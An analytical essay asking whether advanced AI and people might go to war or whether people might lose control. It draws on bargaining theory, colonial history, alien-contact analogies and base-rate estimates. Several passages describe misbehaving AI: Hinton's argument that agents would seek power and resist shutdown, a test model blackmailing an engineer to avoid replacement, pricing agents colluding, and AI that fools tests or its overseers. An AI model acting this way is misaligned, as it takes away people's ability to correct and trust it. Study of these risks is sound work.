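In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, given that both sides lose something in a war. In his example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. A fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

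The same reasoning works for unequal sides. Suppose that the stake is worth 100, that the stronger side would win a war with probability 0.95, and that fighting would cost it 3. It expects 0.95 × 100 − 3 = 92 from war, so it will reject any deal that gives it less, and the weaker side can keep at most 8. If war would cost the weaker side 2, the weaker side expects 5 − 2 = 3 from fighting. Both sides therefore prefer peace as long as the deal leaves the weaker one with something between 3 and 8. In general,

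most the weaker side can keep = 100 × its chance of winning + the stronger side's cost of fighting

Of the 8 the weaker side can keep, 5 comes from its chance of winning and 3 from the damage it can do. Now suppose the stronger side's probability of winning rises to 0.999 and the damage it would suffer falls to 0.5. It then expects 99.4 from war. Peace is still better for both sides, but the weaker side can keep at most 0.6.

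Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what each side could gain, which explains why Erdil's examples work. If the stake is worth only 2 and war still costs 3, the stronger side expects 0.95 × 2 − 3 = −1.1, so attacking would leave it worse off even though it would almost certainly win. With the later figures, however, it expects to gain about 1.5. Having little worth taking is therefore poor protection against an opponent whose costs of war keep falling. The shared rules Erdil describes offer more durable protection, because better weapons do not reduce the harm of losing trading partners' trust. That protection still depends on those partners caring what happens to people.

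A share of 0.6 per cent need not mean poverty if, as Besiroglu expects, people have access to a much larger economy. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* uses a simple formula in which, if AI makes resources s times as productive, people need 1/s of them to be as well off as before. With 8 per cent of the resources, they would break even once productivity reached 12.5 times its starting level, and with 0.6 per cent, once it reached about 167 times. If productivity doubled every year, as output eventually does in Cunningham's thought experiment, it would reach the higher level in under eight years, so Patel and Besiroglu could both be right at different dates.

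The paper itself reaches a gloomier conclusion about an AI that needs nothing from people and does not care about them. People can end up above their baseline only if they could destroy a larger fraction of the AI's potential output than the fraction of resources they need to reach that baseline. If AI has made resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them, so they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Sabotage that destroys a tenth of a young AI economy's output might destroy only a thousandth of a later one's. The outcome depends on whether resources become more useful to people as quickly as the damage people can threaten shrinks relative to the AI's output.

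### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

Both sides in the example would gain by agreeing now that the weaker one may keep 5 forever. The weaker side would get 5 instead of the 3 it expects from war, and the stronger side would get 95 instead of 92. But once the balance of power shifts, the stronger side can reopen the deal and leave the weaker side with 0.6 or less. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party that will grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

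If the shift comes soon, the weaker side may do better to fight at once. Suppose the stake is a stream of income, and only 1 of the 100 arrives before the shift. Even if the stronger side handed over all of that 1, the weaker side would get about 1.6 in total, while fighting now is worth 3. It would rationally choose a war it has a 95 per cent chance of losing. Fearon points out that such a state fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect an attack.

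A slower shift in power leaves time for compensation in advance. If 10 of the 100 arrived before the shift, the stronger side could hand over 5 of them, and both sides would prefer that to war. This fits Powell's (2006) conclusion that large, rapid shifts in power are the ones likely to make bargaining fail.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects such shifts between people and AI. Developers keep making their systems more capable by adding data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI may increasingly improve itself. An AI that offered people generous terms today might be sincere but unable to show that a much more capable later version would honour them.

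The obvious compromises between people and an AI don't solve this, because each one changes who can dictate the next deal. The AI becomes weaker if it accepts an off-switch and stronger if people let it improve itself a little.

Goldstein also expects the two sides to misjudge each other. AI abilities are hard to measure, there has been no earlier war from which to estimate the odds, some officials may assume that AI will always be obedient, and either side might bluff. In Fearon's $100 example, if both people are sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of the $100 can give both that much.

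People do have an advantage that a declining state usually lacks, because they are building the party that is getting stronger. Stopping a training run does far less damage than a war. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and Goldstein proposes a cap on improvements in AI capabilities. But a cap would have to bind rival developers, each of whom would gain by breaking it, and governments have the same difficulty with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence, because it could not trust the rival to keep its promises afterwards.

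The model has limits as a forecast. Fearon does not think fear of a rising power was enough on its own to start the First World War, although German leaders worried a great deal about Russia's growing army. Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks it does not apply when one party is so strong that it would lose almost nothing in a conflict, as when people step on anthills. The commitment problem matters most while people can still do serious damage, which is also when they have the most bargaining power.

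### Japan, Siam and Ethiopia

Three societies that kept their independence in the nineteenth century faced opponents who were getting stronger every decade. Michael Michaud, a retired American diplomat, used one of them, Japan, as a model for contact with aliens in an essay for the website Centauri Dreams. He took Commodore Matthew Perry's voyage there as his example in asking what would happen if the visitors' technology were only about a century ahead, rather than vastly superior, as people usually imagine.

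Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, in July 1853 with four ships, a letter from the American president and orders to open Japanese ports to American trade. Japanese officials told him to go to Nagasaki, the only port open to foreign trade. He refused, fired blanks from his 73 cannon, sent a ship closer to the capital and threatened to deliver the letter by force. The Japanese then received it at a formal ceremony. Perry returned the next February with ten ships and 1,600 men, and Japan signed a treaty after a month of talks.

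Michaud concludes that contact between technologically unequal societies need not lead to armed conflict. When Perry's expedition came to Japan, the Americans used their weapons to intimidate, and the Japanese used ritual to insist on being treated as equals. The two sides had to talk through Dutch interpreters, and Perry wrongly believed he had reached an agreement with representatives of the emperor, when the country's real ruler was the shogun. A reader of the essay added that visitors who ask to see the leader can do harm in a country that has more than one.

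The essay describes the first meeting well, but it stops before Japan had suffered most of the consequences. The treaty of 1854 opened two ports, mainly for supplies. In 1858 the American consul, Townsend Harris, won much wider trading rights by warning that British and French fleets, then at war with China, would come next and demand more. Japan lost the power to set its own tariffs, and foreigners accused of crimes there would be tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese judges. Other powers obtained similar treaties within months. In the 1860s foreign warships bombarded two Japanese ports, and a civil war brought down the shogun's government.

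Japan's new rulers learned Western technology unusually fast. They also rewrote the country's laws on European lines and built a conscript army. They got rid of the foreign courts in 1899 and regained full control of tariffs in 1911, 58 years after Perry's arrival. By then Japan had defeated Russia in the war of 1904–05. Fearon uses that war to show how hidden strength can prevent a deal. Russian leaders would not compromise because they didn't believe Japan would dare to attack, and the Japanese could not convince them otherwise without giving away their plans.

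Rivalry among the powers helped Japan somewhat. When Russian sailors began to build a base on the island of Tsushima in 1861, British warships came and the Russians left. But three years later Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States jointly attacked the port of Shimonoseki. It probably mattered more that these governments had bigger prizes and wars elsewhere. Japan's leaders also avoided the bargain that Tlaxcala had made with Cortés. The last shogun declined French help in the civil war, which kept the conflict from becoming one between outside powers on Japanese soil.

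Siam, now Thailand, owed its independence more heavily to rivalry between stronger powers. It lay between Britain's possessions in Burma and Malaya and France's in Indochina. King Mongkut had watched Britain defeat both Burma and China, and in 1855 he agreed to a treaty with Britain without a fight. The treaty limited import duties to 3 per cent and put British subjects under their own consul's jurisdiction. He then signed similar treaties with other countries so that Britain would not be the only one with an interest in Siam. His son Chulalongkorn brought the provinces under central control and hired foreign advisers, many of them from countries too small to threaten Siam.

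In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. Siam hoped for British support, but Britain advised it to give in, and it surrendered its lands east of the Mekong. Three years later Britain and France promised each other to keep their armies out of Siam's central river basin, because neither wanted the other on its border. They did not consult Siam, and the promise did not cover the outlying provinces, several of which Siam gave up to France in 1907 and to Britain in 1909. Altogether Siam lost close to half the territory it claimed, although it had controlled much of that land only loosely.

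Ethiopia kept its independence by defeating Italy in battle. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy in two languages. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy's services in dealing with other countries, while the Italian text obliged him to, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate. He rejected the Italian claim and prepared for war. He had already bought modern rifles from several suppliers, including Italy, and the French and Russians were glad to help an enemy of Italy. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian force of about 17,000 and killed some 6,000 of them. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October, and Menelik let Italy keep Eritrea, on the coast.

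| Society | What its rulers did | What they conceded | How far rivalry helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Signed treaties, then rebuilt the state and army | Control of tariffs, jurisdiction over foreigners | Somewhat; the powers also acted together |
| Siam | Signed treaties with many countries, gave up land, reformed the government | The same, plus close to half the land it claimed | A great deal, but only for the central region |
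| Ethiopia | Bought rifles and fought | Eritrea | It gave Menelik suppliers; his army won the battle |

Rulers elsewhere tried similar methods and lost. King Thibaw of Burma sought closer ties with France as a counterweight to Britain, which gave the British another reason to invade in 1885. They deposed him within weeks. Madagascar had diplomats, schools and a partly modern army, but in 1890 Britain accepted French control there in return for French acceptance of British control in Zanzibar. France conquered the island five years later. Rivals protect a weaker society when each would rather see it independent than in the other's hands. If they can agree on a division, or if one fears that the other is about to take it first, their rivalry can end its independence.

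Ethiopia's victory did not last either. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941. Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Germany, so they kept their sanctions weak and left out oil. Menelik's rifles had been about as good as the Italians' in 1896, but in 1935 Ethiopia had almost no aircraft. In terms of Fearon's model, Ethiopia had won a good settlement when its chance of victory was high, and Italy broke it after that chance had fallen.

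### Which of these conditions could hold with AI?

Japan had fifteen years between Perry's arrival and the change of government, and several more decades to reform. Forecasts differ on whether people will have that long to prepare for advanced AI. In April 2025 Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, about twenty years away. Two months later, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2033, according to the economist Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). Even Erdil's date would leave much less time than Japan had. People can also use the time to slow AI's arrival, an option the Japanese did not have with Perry.

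Rival powers are likely to exist too, at least at first, since several companies and governments are building advanced AI. Thompson describes how rivalry between superintelligences might protect people even if none of them cared about human welfare. If people can move, a system that takes too much from them will drive them to a competitor and lose what they would have produced. Siam was protected in a different way, since its people mostly stayed where they were while two empires kept each other out. That kind of protection would work only if each AI lost something when a rival controlled people, for example because people run the power stations that both AIs need. Both kinds fail if the AIs can divide the gains between them, as Britain and France did over Madagascar and Zanzibar.

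Thompson argues that a superintelligence without rivals might still not take everything people produce. If it is patient, it will take a share each year and leave them enough to go on producing, much as a secure autocrat taxes his subjects. If it has no long-term interest in people, they could refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays them in advance. He therefore thinks the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He concedes that people fare worse when the AI merely has rivals than when they can punish it, and worst when it rules alone.

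All of this assumes that people produce something the AI wants and cannot produce more cheaply itself. Thompson's argument is strongest while AI still relies on human labour and factories, and weakest once robots can run and repair the whole supply chain.

People will probably also have access to many of the same tools. Menelik could buy rifles because his opponents' rivals sold them, and people can already use AI to write software, search for security flaws and check the work of other AI systems. Unlike a rifle, however, an AI system might not work for whoever uses it, so people who need AI systems to defend themselves against other AI systems have to know that their own are reliable. A copy of the system they fear would be a poor choice. Weaker systems that people understand better might be safer, as long as they can detect what the stronger ones are doing.

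Japan's route to equality is the hardest to repeat. Japanese officers and engineers could learn whatever Western ones had learned, because they had the same kind of brain and needed about the same number of years at school. Once they had, the foreign powers had less and less reason to insist on the old treaties. An AI that learns faster than people, and that its owners can copy thousands of times, would keep advancing while people studied it. Erdil himself told Patel that it was "very unlikely early on" that people would raise their abilities enough to compete.

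If he is right, people would have to keep their independence without ever catching up. Siam did so for decades by being useful to two rivals, but it had no say in where they drew the line. The people of North Sentinel have almost nothing to trade and little power to hurt anyone. They have stayed independent because India's government decided to protect them by law and its officials obey that law. India could repeal it, and the islanders could not stop the repeal.

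## What follows from comparing AI with aliens or another species?

The people of North Sentinel depend on a government of other humans, who can guess what the islanders want because they would want much the same. In comparisons with aliens or another species, the two sides lack that common ground, so the stronger side might want anything.

Stuart Russell used two such comparisons in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In one, a superior alien civilisation emails the United Nations to warn that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. Russell was mocking the lack of preparation for superintelligent AI. He thought a real message from space would cause pandemonium, while the prospect of such AI had caused very little reaction.

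Russell calls his other comparison the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the line that led to people. Gorillas now survive only where people let them. He asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, also compares AI to aliens. "It is like aliens have landed on our planet," he said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* as he left Google in 2023. He thought people hadn't noticed because the aliens "speak very good English". By 2025 he was comparing AI to aliens that were still on their way. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, the written introduction to an interview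 on the podcast Keen On America, reports his view that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an invasion fleet through a telescope.

Russell's aliens announce only that they are coming, whereas the aliens in an invasion fleet have already decided what to do when they arrive.

### The premise the images leave out

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a short version of the argument behind these images in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). His premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and his conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic", but likes it as an intuition pump, a quick example that prompts a judgement. If there is time, he might add that people could not stop superintelligent AIs whose goals turned out to conflict with human interests.

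Spelled out, an argument that people will lose control needs at least three premises:

1. AI systems will be much better than people at gaining and using power.
2. Some of the aims they pursue will conflict with what people need.
3. People, even with help from other AI systems, will be unable to correct or stop them in time.

The comparison with a more powerful species covers only the greater ability. Carlsmith's extra sentence covers the inability to stop AI, but it begins with an "if", so the conflict of aims is still an assumption. (He makes a more rigorous case elsewhere.)

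This assumption is easy to miss with gorillas because everyone knows it was true. People wanted the forest for farms and the animals for meat. But in the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas rose from a low of about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 by 2016. Rangers guarded them, vets treated them and tourists paid to see them. People were far cleverer than gorillas throughout, but those with the most power over the forest had come to want something different.

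The gorilla problem shows that a weaker species depends on what a stronger one wants. That is a good reason to find out what an AI would do with power before giving it any, but it isn't evidence that the AI would do harm. Russell might answer that even protected gorillas have no say in their future, and that he asked about autonomy as well as survival. But a very capable AI that still deferred to people would leave them their autonomy, so this version of the argument also needs a premise about the AI's aims.

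| | People and gorillas | Visiting aliens and people | AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the stronger side more capable? | Yes | Almost certainly, if they can get here | Assumed for the sake of argument |
| Where do its aims come from? | Evolution and culture | Unknown | Mostly training by people |
| Do its aims conflict with the weaker side's needs? | Often, over land and meat | Unknown | Disputed |

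In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said he expects AI agents to seek power and try to stay switched on, whatever their other goals. His reasoning is that an agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America first has to reach an airport, and that gaining power and staying switched on help with almost any goal.

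This argument that AI would be dangerous doesn't depend on comparing it with aliens or gorillas. But Hinton says only that more power would help "other things being equal", and often they are not equal. His traveller would reach North America more reliably if she controlled the airline. She buys a ticket instead, because seizing an airline is difficult, would get her arrested and would seem wrong to her. An AI might not have her scruples, and the practical obstacles would shrink as it became more capable.

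As evidence, Hinton mentioned a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. This was a fictional scenario that Anthropic wrote to test its own model, and the company deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The case shows that a system can behave like this without anyone intending it, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. Hinton put the chance of catastrophe within twenty years at about 20 per cent, and called such numbers "gut feelings".

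Carlsmith regrets that people who talk about AI as a second species see it mainly as a competitor, when meeting a new kind of mind might also call for curiosity and care. If some AIs turn out to be able to suffer, people would have obligations even to the dangerous ones. He compares them to enemy soldiers, who have fears and families too.

### What the search for aliens adds

Researchers who look for extraterrestrial life have argued for decades about what a far stronger visitor would want. In December 1960, a Brookings Institution team led by Donald Michael gave NASA a report that Rehman later treated as perhaps the closest analogue to the arrival of superintelligence. Rehman dates the report to 1961, when Congress reprinted it. Only about two of its 186 pages concern the discovery of alien life, according to *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*, a later Brookings account.

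Michael's team thought contact would most likely come by radio. They noted that some societies had disintegrated after meeting unfamiliar ones, and that the survivors had usually had to change their values and behaviour. But they also thought the news might unite humanity, or become "one of the facts of life but probably not one calling for action", so citing the report only for its warnings of upheaval is selective. They recommended research into how people and their leaders react to dramatic, unfamiliar events, partly to work out whether governments should release or withhold such news.

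Fifty years later, in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) complained that most writers still assumed a single scenario that matched their own hopes or fears. They set out a wide range of scenarios and sorted them into beneficial, neutral and harmful. For example, aliens might help humans avoid a catastrophe, fail to notice humans or eat them. They warn that their long list of harmful scenarios does not mean harm is likely.

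Baum and colleagues expect any aliens who contact us to be far more advanced than we are. People have had radio for only about a century, so another civilisation is unlikely to have developed it at almost the same time. The aliens would then decide how contact went. This is the gorilla problem again, except that Baum and colleagues consider many aims the aliens might have, while the invasion fleet has only one.

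Several harmful scenarios of alien contact involve no hostility. Aliens who valued every life equally might still destroy humanity if they could use Earth's resources to support more lives. Others might accidentally crush people during an unrelated manoeuvre, or release an AI that harmed us. Misaligned AI is more like these aliens than like an invasion fleet, because its makers would probably have given it a purpose unrelated to conquest.

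Baum and colleagues also give reasons for hope about aliens, but these depend on a civilisation having survived for a long time, so they do not carry over to a newly trained AI. Aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, so those old enough to reach us may be peaceful. If any civilisation could keep expanding rapidly through the galaxy, we would probably have seen signs of it by now, so the survivors may have learned to live within limits. Developers select an AI for being useful and passing tests, which could favour systems that are cooperative or systems that are merely good at seeming so.

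Stephen Hawking expected a visit by aliens to go much as Columbus's arrival had gone for Native Americans. The astronomer Jill Tarter thought a civilisation much older than ours must have become cooperative to last so long. Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, object that both fearful and hopeful forecasts rest on popular versions of human history that are partial and politicised. They credit this point to the anthropologist Kathryn Denning's *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented* (2013). One of their own examples is the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who left colonised peoples out of "we" when he argued in 1975 that aliens would have colonised the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth".

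Denning described the habit in an earlier paper, *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006). She found that scientists who search for aliens are more likely than historians and anthropologists to reason from one culture instead of comparing many, and that they extrapolate further. One of her examples is Christiaan Huygens, who in 1698 started from dark spots on Jupiter and inferred clouds, then rain, plants, animals and eventually creatures who studied astronomy. A historian would say only that each step might lead to the next if many conditions were met.

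The history of the conquests supports her. Hawking's picture of Columbus, like the popular story of Cortés, leaves out local armies with their own aims. Michaud started instead from Commodore Perry's arrival in Japan and reached a much less alarming forecast.

Hickman and Boatright (2017), in *Stranger danger*, think Denning goes too far in the other direction. She suggested that early modern encounters may look less bad in the long run because they produced vibrant hybrid societies. Hickman and Boatright reply that the peoples who died out are not here to disagree. This is a fair reply, because a more accurate history of conquest does not make it harmless. But they also support Denning's point about simplified history by mistakenly counting the Tasmanians among the extinct. Thousands of people of Aboriginal descent live in Tasmania today.

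Hickman and Boatright also drew up a table of encounters that ended badly, from Europeans and Native Americans to brown rats and the tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand. The cell for two unrelated species with human-level intelligence is marked "no data". If AI belongs in a table of animals at all, it would go in that cell.

NASA's *Archaeology, anthropology and interstellar communication* quotes advice to the agency to treat historical analogies as rough guides and to prefer cases in which ideas passed between cultures to cases of physical contact. Medieval Europe, for example, recovered much of Greek science through Arabic translations of authors who were long dead. This kind of contact is a fair comparison for a chatbot that answers questions, but a poor one for an AI agent that can run computers and move money, because manuscripts can convey ideas but can't act.

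### Aliens that people build

People choose whether to build AI, but they would have no such choice about an alien invasion. Building AI is more like broadcasting messages to the stars, which is also disputed. Hickman and Boatright report that the writer David Brin opposes such broadcasts because he does not want his children's destiny "gambled with". With AI too, a small group could take a risk on everyone's behalf. However, developers can keep correcting an AI for as long as they control it, whereas nobody can call back a radio message.

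Carlsmith mentions the most important difference in a parenthesis, that "we get to build the aliens in question". Visitors from space would arrive with their aims already settled. Developers choose what an AI learns from and which behaviour to reward, so they have some influence over its aims, which the comparison leaves out. Nicholas Thompson, interviewing Hinton, relayed the view of another AI pioneer, Yann LeCun, that people would have to design bad intentions into a system. Hinton answered that a system can develop them without anyone's help. Both could cite training as support, since it usually produces roughly the behaviour developers want, but developers can reward only what they see, and a system that aims to help people may behave the same in a test as one that aims to pass the test.

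Hinton's own remedy relies on this difference. He proposes giving AI strong maternal instincts towards people, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a more powerful being is built to care for a weaker one. We could not give such instincts to an approaching alien fleet, and nobody yet knows how to give them reliably to an AI. Even if the remedy worked, the AI could still make many decisions for people, as a devoted mother does for her child.

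AI also learns from human writing. Hickman and Boatright doubt that people would understand much beyond mathematics in an alien message, because words get their meaning from a shared way of life. Chatbots have no such trouble with human language. Barnett complains that talk of aliens makes people picture beings who share no history with us, and he is plainly right that AI differs from aliens in this respect. But an AI that understands people well could use that understanding to deceive them, as confidence tricksters do, and human writing contains plenty of instruction in how to do it.

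To illustrate the danger of assuming too much kinship, Carlsmith tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaskan grizzly bears for thirteen summers until one killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. A man who helped to clear the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects AIs to be "wearing human costumes", because developers train them to seem human and an AI might benefit from seeming more human than it is. We can reasonably assume that a stranger who speaks warmly and fluently has a human mind with human needs, but we can't assume this of an AI that speaks the same way.

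Developers can also look inside an AI and change any number in its network, which no alien visitor is likely to allow. Carlsmith compares this to seeing the nerves of small sea creatures through their transparent skin. "We've got neurons for days," he writes. "But what are we seeing?" Researchers can connect some patterns in a network with particular ideas, and can change how a system behaves by adjusting them, but they cannot yet determine its aims with any confidence. This access is an advantage over dealing with aliens, and it may grow, but relying on it today would be rash if the system might be hiding something.

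An alien fleet would arrive on a particular day, whereas AI arrives in a series of versions. People can study each version and correct mistakes before the next. This is a large advantage if lessons from weaker systems still hold for stronger ones and there is enough time between versions, but Carlsmith finds very fast progress "worryingly plausible".

A drawback of gradual arrival is that no single version of AI alarms people, because each seems only a little stranger than the one they have got used to. Hinton promised to speculate about why the public is not more scared in an MIT lecture called *Living with Alien Beings*, and his image of an invasion fleet may be an attempt to make people react to the whole change at once. In the July 2025 interview he used a tiger cub instead, which fits gradual arrival better because the owner can still decide what to do while it is small. But developers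 can change what the next AI is like, whereas a tiger cub can only grow into a tiger.

Finally, aliens who could cross space would bring their own supplies, whereas AI depends on chip factories, power stations and the people who run them. This gives people leverage over AI, but people can also come to depend on AI. A hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system cannot easily switch it off. Whichever side can replace the other first will have the stronger position, and many AI companies are working to replace human labour.

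### Would AIs act as one side?

Baum and colleagues note that alien visitors might be divided into factions that want different things, just as people would be divided about how to receive them. Phrases like "the aliens" or "a second species" obscure this by suggesting a single opponent. Wright and Oman-Reagan mention that the assumption that a whole species forms one uniform civilisation is common enough in this field to have a name, the monocultural fallacy.

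AI already comes from several companies and countries, and different owners use it for conflicting purposes. Erdil compares AIs with young people, who don't band together against the old. The comparison suggests that having something in common is not enough for an alliance. The young love their parents and grandparents, compete with one another and expect to be old themselves one day. Patel's answer about copies is partly persuasive, because copies of one AI have far more in common than people of the same generation do.

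Copies of an AI system can share what they learn more directly than students, who would have to read one another's books. Hinton explained that developers can train many copies of one network separately and then combine the results, so each copy benefits from what all the others have seen.

But similar agents don't necessarily cooperate. If two copies each aim to please their own user, they will oppose each other whenever their users do, like twins who each want the whole inheritance. If both want the world to be a certain way, they have a reason to cooperate whoever is running them. The usual example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care which copy makes them. Patel's point is therefore strong for aims of that kind but weak for personal loyalty to a user.

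Economic experiments offer some evidence about coordination between AI agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AI agents set prices for rival sellers in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, partly out of concern about price wars, although nobody had told them to collude.

That shows AI agents can cooperate without people arranging it, but it is much weaker evidence that all AIs would form an alliance. Each agent was trying to earn money for its own seller, and avoiding a price war served that goal. A pricing experiment cannot show whether AIs would trust one another when betrayal would benefit them more, or whether they would work together for years towards their own aims. It does give developers a reason to check whether an AI they use as a guard will cooperate with the AI it is guarding.

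People could also lose out to AIs that have not formed an alliance against them. Farmers, hunters and loggers separately reduced the number of gorillas because they wanted land, food or money.

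## Can precedents be counted to give a probability?

Gorillas, the Aztec Empire and the nawabs of Bengal all lost power to more capable newcomers. To estimate a probability, someone could list every such encounter as a reference class, as the warden did with her islands, and use the share that ended badly as the base rate for advanced AI. Insurers price car policies similarly, without knowing how any particular driver will crash, but they have records of millions of drivers, including those who never crashed.

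### Three conquests or thirty expeditions

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If something has happened k times in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely before the first trial, so it gives a probability of one half when there is no record. It also assumes that the trials are independent and that the underlying rate stays the same.

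If we count only the expeditions of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, all three succeeded, so Laplace's rule gives the next small expedition a 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent, chance of success. If we add five that failed, such as Narváez's in Florida, the estimate falls to 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent. If thirty comparable expeditions set out and only those three succeeded, it is 4 ÷ 32, or 12.5 per cent. The estimate changes only because more failures have been recorded and counted, while our knowledge of the three conquests stays the same.

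Nobody has a complete list of the failed expeditions. We know what happened to Narváez's men largely because one of the four survivors wrote a book about it, and an expedition whose members all drowned may have left no account. Suppose that 27 of 30 expeditions failed but only nine of those failures were recorded. A careful historian would count three successes in twelve and, using Laplace's rule of succession, estimate a 29 per cent chance of success. The full list would give 12.5 per cent.

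The successes are not independent either, so together they provide less evidence than unrelated conquests would. Pizarro had learned from interviewing Cortés, and Old World epidemics weakened both of the empires the two men attacked.

### What Freitas-Groff counted

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected dozens of base rates for what might happen after people build superhuman AGI. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this before. He drew on forecasting research, which suggests that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. The table gives his estimates of the chance of human extinction within fifty years.

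| Reference class | Examples of what he counted | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Large animals that died out after people arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions | Threatening inventions, none of which ended humanity | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Defective products | Recalled cars, withdrawn drugs | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths listed in a database of AI incidents | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
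| Other extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The top average is more than a thousand times the bottom one, and the ranges within a class can be just as wide. About half of all species of large animals died out as people spread around the world. If humans are the only species that resembles a superintelligence, the estimate is 50 per cent. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Spread over all eight, the estimate falls to about 6 per cent, and over some 450 species of primate it falls to 0.1 per cent. He included all three figures in his average.

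Dividing by eight treats an orang-utan as being as good a stand-in for superintelligence as a person. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet never controlled what happened to mice. This can support either side. It could mean that superior intelligence rarely leads to dominance and humans are a fluke, or that it leads to dominance only above some level, which a superintelligence would pass.

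He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. People took thousands of years to cause those extinctions, so an AI that changed the world no faster would do almost nothing in its first fifty years. If the pace instead depends on how much computation a species or an AI has done, fifty years would be plenty of time. He weighted the two assumptions equally.

Freitas-Groff went through a historical list of inventions and picked out those that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity. They fell into nine kinds, and none ended humanity. He estimated the probability with the formula (k + ½) ÷ (n + 1), where k is the number of extinctions and n is the number of cases. It is similar to Laplace's formula but assumes that very high and very low rates are more likely than middling ones. With no extinctions in nine kinds of invention, it gives 5 per cent, while Laplace's gives 9. When he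 counted 81 separate inventions instead, the result fell to 0.6 per cent.

Such a short record rules out very little. If each of the nine kinds had carried a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity, people would still have had a 13 per cent chance of surviving all of them. The record also has a selection effect that no archive can correct, because nobody could compile a record that included human extinction. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural threats such as asteroids, but it also applies to inventions. Philosophers disagree about how much to allow for it.

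### A hundredfold difference between two averages

To combine the classes, he weighted them by how informative he found them. He gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to other extinction threats, and far less to the rest. The arithmetic mean, which adds the weighted estimates, was almost 4 per cent. The geometric mean, which multiplies instead of adding and which he applied to the odds, was 0.03 per cent.

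The arithmetic mean of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent is about 5 per cent, because the smaller number barely affects it. Their geometric mean is 0.1 per cent, which is 100 times smaller than the first number and 100 times larger than the second. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the classes is right but we don't know which, while the geometric mean makes more sense if every class is a noisy measurement of the same thing. Freitas-Groff reports both, and says that different ways of combining and interpreting the classes give probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

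He separately estimated how much of the resources now available to people would come under AI control. He based this on how much land people use, how much wealth governments and companies own, how often major inventions transformed the world, and how much work machines could take over. The averages were 16 and 26 per cent. He calls this takeover, but it is mostly an estimate of a share, not a probability. It would also include AI that ran farms and factories exactly as their owners wished, so it does not mean there is a one-in-five chance that people will lose control.

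Freitas-Groff calls his work a "rough, non-academic exercise" full of subjective judgements. So few people had died in AI incidents that none of the curves he fitted to the deaths passed a statistical test, and he considers these incidents an uninformative reference class for extinction. Some of his arithmetic is also rough, since two of his published averages lie outside the range of the numbers being averaged.

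He thinks the precedents justify taking the risk seriously, and that estimates of existential risk in the single digits or low double digits, in percent, are consistent with them. Anyone who derives a high chance of extinction from precedents has to rely on what people did to large animals. When readers asked about his own views, he said his final estimates were higher than these starting points.

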